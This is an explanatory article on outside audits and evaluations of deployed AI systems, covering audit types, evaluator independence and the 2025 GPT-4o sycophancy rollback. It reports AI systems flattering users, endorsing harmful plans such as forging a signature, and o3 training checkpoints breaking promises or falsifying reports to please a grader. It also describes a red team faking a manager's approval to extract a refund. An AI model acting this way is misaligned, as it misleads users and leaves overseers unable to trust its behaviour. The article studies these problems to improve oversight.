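# Independent external evaluation and audit of deployed AI systems

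## What an independent audit of an AI system is

In an independent audit of an AI system, someone outside the company responsible for the system checks it or the company against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion. Older industries have long worked this way. Outside accountants examine a company's books before investors rely on them, and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. AI companies mostly test their own systems, and most of what the public knows about those systems comes from the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular audits of the leading developers, argues that AI now gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

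*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that writers have used the word "audit" for many quite different ways of evaluating software. A reader who hears that outsiders "audited" a model may therefore picture something like a financial audit, even if the outsiders only spent a few weeks questioning the model and signed an agreement to keep its answers confidential.

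### The system and the people around it

Training produces a model, which is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People rarely use a model on its own. A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring, in real use by the public or inside a company. The same model can behave quite differently in a homework helper and a bank's help desk, because the instructions differ and only the help desk can look up an account.

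The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator is the organisation that runs the system for users and gains from its use, and the user is the person who types the question. The developer and operator are often the same company. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. But Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other firms that deploy systems they didn't build.

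So it matters which of these an examiner looked at. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to developers, because developers control the basic abilities and behaviour of models that many other products are built on. They accept that this leaves work undone. An audit of a firm that builds on a developer's model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model, and even a well-audited model needs fresh assessment in the particular high-risk setting where an operator uses it. They call it "abstraction error" to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole.

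### The kinds of examination

Several activities are called testing or auditing. They differ in the question they try to answer, what the examiner compares the system against, and what they produce.

| Exercise | Question | Point of comparison | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the system do, or what does it tend to do? | A set of tasks, often with scores from people or other models | A measurement |
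| Red teaming | Can someone who is trying make the system fail or cause harm? | The limits the system should keep to | Weaknesses, with the inputs that exposed them |
| Verification | Is this particular statement true? | The statement | Confirmation or refutation |
| Audit | Does the system or company live up to its claims, or to a standard? | Claims, policies, standards or laws | A reasoned conclusion |
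| Certification | Can others rely on the system meeting these requirements? | A fixed list of requirements | A certificate |
| Continuous monitoring | Has anything important changed? | Earlier behaviour, or the assumptions behind an earlier audit | Alerts and trends |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong in this case, and why? | What should have happened | An account of causes, usually with remedies |

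The other exercises rely heavily on evaluation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a set of tests. As the company says, the claim is only as sound as those tests.

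Red teaming depends more than automated testing on the skill of the people doing it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two styles. In one, an expert works through the known steps of a particular crime, for example, and sees how much the model helps with each. In the other, the expert starts from a goal as broad as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get. Both take a lot of expert time, so red teams test fewer scenarios than automated tests do and usually try each one only once. A red team can therefore prove that a weakness exists, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users will run into it.

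Verification is narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues give the example of checking a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit may include many such checks, along with evaluations and interviews, and writers on AI tend to treat the final judgement as part of it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* says an audit must have an outcome, such as pass or fail, because otherwise the people who depend on it don't know what to do next. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) separate the judgement from the audit in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST. They treat an audit as a way to gather evidence, like testing or inspection. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, and someone issues a formal statement that it does, called an attestation.

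Certification adds a document that outsiders can rely on. *Conformity assessment*, an introduction from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for evaluations to support certifying an advanced AI system as "safe". A certificate that a company follows a documented procedure is more limited but more feasible.

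Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust models, operators rewrite instructions, and users change their habits. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Detecting that change requires continuous monitoring.

### One chatbot, examined seven ways

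Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website to advise customers about refunds. The retailer, known as the operator, rents the model from a developer and adds written instructions, a tool that fetches the refund policy, another that looks up orders, and a filter for abusive language. The policy allows 30 days for returning unwanted goods and two years for faulty ones. Nobody has noticed that when a customer mentions the date of purchase before the defect, the chatbot often wrongly applies the 30-day rule and says the deadline has passed.

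The retailer's staff begin with an evaluation. They write 500 refund questions with known answers, and the chatbot gets 97% right. The test reveals some wrong answers about sale items but misses the main fault, because the staff always put the defect first, as in "My kettle is broken. I bought it in March."

A red team then spends a week trying to get money out of the chatbot. One member pastes in a message that looks like a manager's approval, and the chatbot promises a refund that the retailer does not owe. The evaluation could not have caught this, since none of its 500 imaginary customers was lying. The red team also misses the main fault, because its members are looking for refunds they should not get, and none of them thinks to play an honest customer who is refused a refund.

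The retailer's website also states that an employee reviews every refusal above 100 euros. Talking to the chatbot can't show whether this is true, so an examiner compares three months of these refusals with the staff's records and finds that a third never reached an employee.

An auditor uses the retailer's published policy and the consumer law as criteria, draws 400 real conversations at random, and works out what each customer was owed. The main fault the auditor finds is that one in eight customers with faulty goods got the wrong answer. The auditor also reads the 500 test questions and sees why the score of 97% was so high. The auditor concludes that the system does not meet the retailer's own policy on faulty goods. This conclusion depends on access to the conversation records, and an auditor with only the public chat window might well have repeated the staff's mistake.

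The retailer repairs the fault, and a certifier confirms in writing that the version in use on 1 March meets a list of requirements. The certificate's value depends on what the list covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord and so gives no confidence in the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the chatbot's data protection could be accurate but contain nothing about refunds.

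In June the developer replaces the model with a newer one, and the share of customers whom the chatbot turns away jumps overnight from 9% to 15%. Continuous monitoring catches the jump, which an audit in March could not have done. But monitoring for sudden changes would not have caught the original fault, because it was there from the first day and never caused a sudden change in the figures.

Finally, the chatbot refuses a refund to a customer with a faulty heater, who keeps using it and has a fire. An investigator reconstructs the conversation and finds that the tool for fetching the policy had failed for a few seconds, so the chatbot had answered from what the model learned about refunds in training. A sample of 400 conversations was unlikely to include a failure this rare. The investigation explains the case and suggests a remedy, but it doesn't show how many other customers were affected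 by the same failure.

### First, second and third parties

People inside or outside the company can carry out any of these exercises. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies examiners by their relation to what they examine. In a first-party examination, the examiner is the product's provider or a consultant whom the provider hires and whose work it controls. In a second-party examination, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. In a third-party examination, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

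The retailer in the example is a first party when it tests its own chatbot and a second party when it tests the developer's model before renting it. Regulators are harder to classify, because ISO gives those that protect consumers as an example of second parties, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in a separate category.

Some of the literature on AI instead classifies auditors by whether they have a contract with the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under European law, defines a second party as a contractor that sells audits to the developer, such as one of the big accounting firms, and a third party as an organisation that has no contract with the developer. An accounting firm that the retailer pays to audit its chatbot would be a second party under this definition, but could be a third party under ISO's if the retailer did not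 control the work. Brundage and colleagues also allow for paid third parties, though they worry about the payment and urge research into other ways to fund audits. In AI policy, "third party" more commonly means any examiner that is neither the company examined nor its customer. An examiner can meet this broad definition without being independent in any deeper sense.

### How outside examination of AI developed

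Outside audits of commercial algorithms are older than chatbots. The best known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial systems that label a face in a photograph as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their share of women in parliament and range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Such a gap could easily go unnoticed on the standard test sets of the time. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, and darker-skinned women only 4.4% and 7.4%, so a system could misclassify many of these women and still score well overall.

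*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) checked whether publishing the *Gender Shades* audit had made a difference. Within seven months, all three audited companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. Public naming seems to have had an effect, but this is not a clean experiment because there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they had also improved. The method also spread. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of image software back to *Gender Shades*.

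Language models were harder to audit because they have no single task with a right answer for every input. In 2023, before the release of GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR. The team also did similar work with Anthropic. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement that was online by May 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, though many people thought it had. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The agreement gave METR no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected those findings to affect release decisions. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out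 particular abilities), and they never had the final version.

Governments became involved at about the same time. Britain began to build its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Early on, it tested models before and after release and agreed to do joint testing with its American counterpart. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the two institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such institutes are government-backed scientific offices, and few have regulatory powers. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion from around 2025 counted ten such institutes or similar bodies worldwide, of which only the EU's AI Office was a regulator.

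In 2026, attention turned from models to the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a model can do harm without reaching the public, for instance if it is used inside the company or stolen, so auditors also have to examine security, internal use and how the company makes safety decisions. It proposes grading audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI that January, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). By September, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, which can include having evaluators work inside the company for a time.

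The older kind of work also continues. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it now lists incident investigations with developers as part of its work. Most of this still requires the companies' consent, as Axios reported in July. That has begun to change in Illinois, where a law signed the same month will require the largest developers to commission third-party audits from 2028. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits.

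## Why operators and users can miss a system's faults

Laws that require outside audits, such as the one in Illinois, assume that outsiders will find faults the company would not have found by itself. This isn't obvious. The company has the conversation records, the people who built the system and far more money for testing, while an outsider may get only a few weeks with it. The argument that outsiders can nevertheless see more runs as follows:

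1. Operators tune a system to score well on what they measure.
2. Those measures leave out some harms, including harms to people who never use the system.
3. Tuning can make the omitted faults harder for the operator and the users to see.
4. The operator gains from a favourable verdict on its own system.
5. So an observer with other measures and other interests can find faults that the operator and the users miss.

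This argument depends on how companies tune their systems and how people react to them, and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. The evidence on tuning and on people's reactions is uneven. Most of it concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them when they don't deserve it.

### Tuning a system to its operator's measures

In an interaction loop, people respond to a system, the operator measures their responses, and the operator adjusts the system so that the next version scores better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI gives it prompts and scores its responses using "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, a method known as reinforcement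 learning. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the new version, has staff try it out, and conducts an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

For a chatbot like this, the premise about tuning is true almost by design, but the mix of measures varies. A score for correctness can offset a score for popularity, and OpenAI believes its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy.

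Even when an operator can't retrain the model, its staff can create a slower feedback loop that keeps faults in place. If a retailer's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund for faulty goods, a customer who doesn't know the policy may thank it for a clear answer and leave. Satisfaction scores rise and refunds fall, so a manager who watches those figures keeps the instructions that caused the error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

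In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among several changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

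OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

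Accounts differ on how much the testers understood. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. OpenAI's account would mean that the company missed the fault, while the employees' account would mean that people inside saw it but the company gave more weight to the figures. In that case, a better internal test would have helped only if managers had acted on it.

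OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that pleases someone on the first day may annoy or mislead them after a month, but a short A/B test mostly records the first reaction.

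The rollback didn't remove the fault entirely. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, not only the latest, as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because going back to an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

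Controlled experiments suggest that the A/B result was not due to chance, although their results differ on the extent of the preference. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot sided with some of them and against the others. People whose chatbot agreed with them rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

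However, the disagreeing chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation rather than with neutral advice, and some of the difference may come from a dislike of condemnation.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned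 objective advice. In another of the paper's experiments, 391 people rated a flattering chatbot above a neutral one for emotional support but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. So at least some users seem to know they are choosing comfort over information.

The most useful evidence about an operator's incentives comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions: the default alone, accuracy first, mild flattery and strong flattery. In a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions, the accuracy-first version scored lower than the default on both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). But the flattering versions did no better than the default, perhaps partly because the default was already agreeable. On one set of questions with two possible answers, it sided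 with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time.

An operator in this position would gain little by making the system more flattering but would lose approval by making it more candid. The ratings may partly reflect a colder tone, because the instructions did not separate tone from disagreement. In the second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's advice. Candour brought no measurable benefit there either, as the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

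Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions without human participants, using one test of general knowledge and another in which a simulated user repeatedly argued against the model's answer.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mild flattery | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strong flattery | 53.6% | 8.7% |

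An operator that ran only the knowledge test would conclude that the four systems were equally good.

### Harms that users' ratings leave out

A thumbs-up records the opinion of the person who gives it. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other party cannot rate the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. Participants also wrote letters to the other party, and 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

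The same researchers gave 11 models statements about harmful plans. In one, the writer considers pretending to have sent some documents earlier, and in another, pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Of the replies that clearly took a position, 47% endorsed the action. User feedback may not reveal this fault, because the user who gets help with the forged signature may be delighted, and the person who receives it is not a user.

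Ratings can also miss harm to users that appears elsewhere in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Compared with people who had a neutral chatbot, those with a flattering one felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The effect is small, and they spent no less time with others. Still, an operator that surveyed its users after each chat would have recorded only the improvement.

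Sometimes an operator misses a fault because it hasn't looked for it. In spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show a kind of harm that the company's measures at the time were not designed to detect, although they can't show how common the crises were or what part the chatbot played in each.

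### How tuning can hide a fault

There is some evidence for the stronger claim that tuning makes a fault harder for users to notice. It comes from what people wrote about the chatbots after the quarrel experiments. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they mentioned objectivity about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one, so asking users whether the advice was impartial would probably not have exposed the difference. But ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery in the April update almost immediately, so users seem to miss flattery only when it is moderate.

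Reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what a model does, can also mislead the operator. The model may learn to do what its developer intends or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the model acts the same either way, so the developer can't tell which it learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation. The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then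 did the same task, and the researchers compared how often each showed a given behaviour:

gap = rate when the grader rewards it and the leadership opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership wants it

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers used invented documents because a model that read such statements in its instructions might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

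In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a piece of coding. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

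The result also held for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions matched the grader's preference more often than the earlier ones. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less, which suggests that they had not simply become better at learning from the documents. On two of the four main sets of tasks, though, the increase was small or uncertain.

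These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or the user. It usually identified the right one, but it failed to pick out the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks. Even so, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism. A model that has learned to follow the grader may answer honestly in the operator's test only because it has picked up that the test rewards honesty. More training against the same grader could then improve the score without fixing the fault.

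### What the operator gains from a good result

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that organisational biases and commercial priorities often constrain a company's internal reviews. They don't measure this effect, but the history of ChatGPT offers some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, OpenAI treated the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

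An operator also has reasons to want to know about its system's faults. The April update embarrassed OpenAI within hours, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. But these reasons are strongest when a fault is quick, visible and easy to trace to the product. If a harm is slow or falls on someone who isn't a customer, the operator may never face consequences for it, while delaying a release hurts the operator immediately. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when OpenAI's figures were good but a few testers were uneasy.

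### What a second test is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and the operator's test catches 80% of these and never raises a false alarm. The test stops 80 faulty systems and passes the other 20, along with the 900 sound ones. Of the 920 systems that pass, 2.2% are faulty. The value of a second test depends on whether it catches those 20.

| Second test | Faulty systems that pass both | Share of passing systems that are faulty |
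|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catches 80%, misses independent of the first test's | 4 | 0.4% |
| Catches 80%, misses the same faults | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catches only 40%, misses independent of the first test's | 12 | 1.3% |

A weak test that covers some of the existing tests' blind spots is more useful here than a strong test that shares them. OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and an A/B test before the April update, and none of them stopped the release. A larger A/B test would probably have added nothing, because it would only have measured the same user approval more precisely. The testers' unease was cruder evidence, but it pointed to a problem that the other checks had missed.

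Retraining failed systems until they pass leaves more undetected faults than discarding them. Suppose the operator retrains the 80 systems that fail, and this removes the fault in half of them but only teaches the other half to pass the test. All 1,000 systems now pass, but 60 of them, or 6%, are faulty. A second test that was never used for tuning and catches 80% of the 60 would reduce the faulty share of passing systems to about 1.3%.

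The figure of 0.4% for two strong tests is optimistic, since some faults are hard for anyone to find and real tests will miss some of the same ones. The calculation would also apply if the second tester were a separate team inside the company that used different measures. But an outsider can add a conclusion that doesn't come from the people who want to release the system, and that they can't quietly overrule.

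### Objections to relying on outsiders

One fair objection is that internal teams know the system best and can run tests that few others can. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company tested how dangerous gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, could become if someone retrained them for harm. The tests required infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the big laboratories, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI also has data that outsiders lack. Once it decided to look for psychological distress, it could analyse a sample of users' conversations and estimate that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

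This supports giving outsiders more information rather than doing without them. OpenAI's own experts had sensed the problem with the April update before it got through, so the cause was not a lack of expertise. OpenAI says that outside assessments protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". But reviewers who see only the company's experiments can miss whatever those experiments left out.

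Another objection is that complaints and competition correct faults without an auditor. Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the April update within days, faster than most audits could have reported. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions, and Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Lawsuits and press reports probably encouraged further changes, and no formal audit was necessary.

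Competition also pushed OpenAI toward a friendlier chatbot. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the October warning to staff said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. That may be too pessimistic, since the extra flattery in Naveed and Fain's study did not increase approval. But complaints can only correct faults that people notice and can trace to the system. If a chatbot tells someone not to bother apologizing to a friend, for example, the friend doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

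The last objection is that outsiders have biases too. They may depend on a company for payment or access, or earn attention by finding something alarming. Their standards are also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit forum's verdicts to decide when a user was in the wrong, and all their participants lived in the United States. The forum's members may not share everyone's morals, so a chatbot that departs from their verdict is not necessarily faulty.

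Biased or careless outside evaluators can do real damage. If the second test in the calculation wrongly failed 5% of sound systems, it would stop 45 of them to catch 16 faulty ones, and almost three quarters of its alarms would be false. Operators need a way to contest such findings, and they can do so only if the evaluator discloses its standard and its evidence. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, repeated their comparison using judgements from paid online workers instead of the forum's members, and the main result held.

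## What makes an evaluator independent

An outside evaluation is most useful when the evaluator doesn't share the operator's blind spots or its wish for a good result. Working for a different organisation doesn't guarantee this. Evaluators may still rely on the operator for money, a future job or permission to test again, and any of these can lead them to soften a report without being asked.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's rule of thumb for spotting conflicts of interest. Staff write down every detail of a colleague's possible conflict and of that colleague's part in the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would trust the assessment materially less. Under this rule, independence is a matter of degree, and appearances count as well as actual influence. But staff still have to work out which conflicts to look for. Conflicts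 can arise in at least seven areas, and an evaluator can have a problem in only one of them.

### Seven kinds of dependence

A company shouldn't own its evaluator, but ownership by a competitor is harder to judge. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Joe Bak-Coleman raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. But Goodfire also wants to keep working with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

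Evaluators widely agree that their fee must not depend on their findings. Even a fixed fee can compromise independence if the company can hire someone else next year, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose the next fee. Companies can also provide support in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

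An evaluator can earn more from other business tied to a developer than from evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's evaluators and requires evaluators not to depend on the company financially. Large consultancies earn money by helping other businesses adopt AI. If one of them received 1 million euros for evaluating a developer and 50 million for installing that developer's models at banks and insurers, a damning report would threaten the 50 million even if the evaluation fee were proper.

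Staff ties include past jobs, future jobs, friendships and marriages. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. That evaluator had no obligation to Anthropic yet, but had an obvious reason to avoid displeasing the company.

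An evaluator can depend on a company's employees for money even when the company gives nothing. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave no money. But if those employees stopped giving because a report upset them, Transluce would lose more than a third of its income.

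An evaluator can be free to publish all its findings but have no say in what it examines. For instance, the retailer with the faulty refund chatbot could hire an honest evaluator to check only its data protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

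An evaluator's dependence on being invited back is the hardest kind to remove, because only the developer can provide a model that it hasn't released. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR has admitted that keeping good relations with companies affected its judgement calls. In an older fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. These admissions are believable because they embarrass METR, but they don't show what its judgements would otherwise have been.

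### The AEF-1 standard

The evaluators' own answer to these problems is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, co-developed the standard, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The rules were therefore written by people whose organisations must follow them. Professions often begin this way, and evaluators know better than anyone where the pressure on them comes from, but they also have a reason to write rules they can already meet.

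SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard gives a good idea of what the conditions mean in practice.

| Condition | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Tests versions close to the one the public will get, asks for versions without safety filters, and reports when access was too limited |
| Few conflicts of interest | Accepts no pay that depends on results, gives developers no control over its work, and discloses funding |
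| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its own reports |
| Transparent methods and results | Discloses which tests it ran, with which settings and on which version of the model |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, and notes whether this affects the conclusions |

Three clauses deal most directly with independence. Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, and section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist at the end restates the clauses as questions, and evaluators can publish their answers with a report. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously"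 works for the system's provider or a direct competitor.

In September 2026, the Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people had signed at publication. The letter says companies should rely on evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings.

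### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November 2026, criticized that letter, arguing that the Forum's members are too entangled with the AI industry to call themselves independent. People involved in the Forum then pointed him to AEF-1, and he reports no other reply. On 3 December he published a second post about the loopholes in AEF-1.

His best-supported complaint concerns the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is holding a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". Medical and scientific journals settled this long ago by asking about a period of time. The journal PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Besides the job talks at Anthropic, Bak-Coleman found two cases that a similar rule would probably have caught:

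- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in autumn 2025. METR credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others, but his former job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

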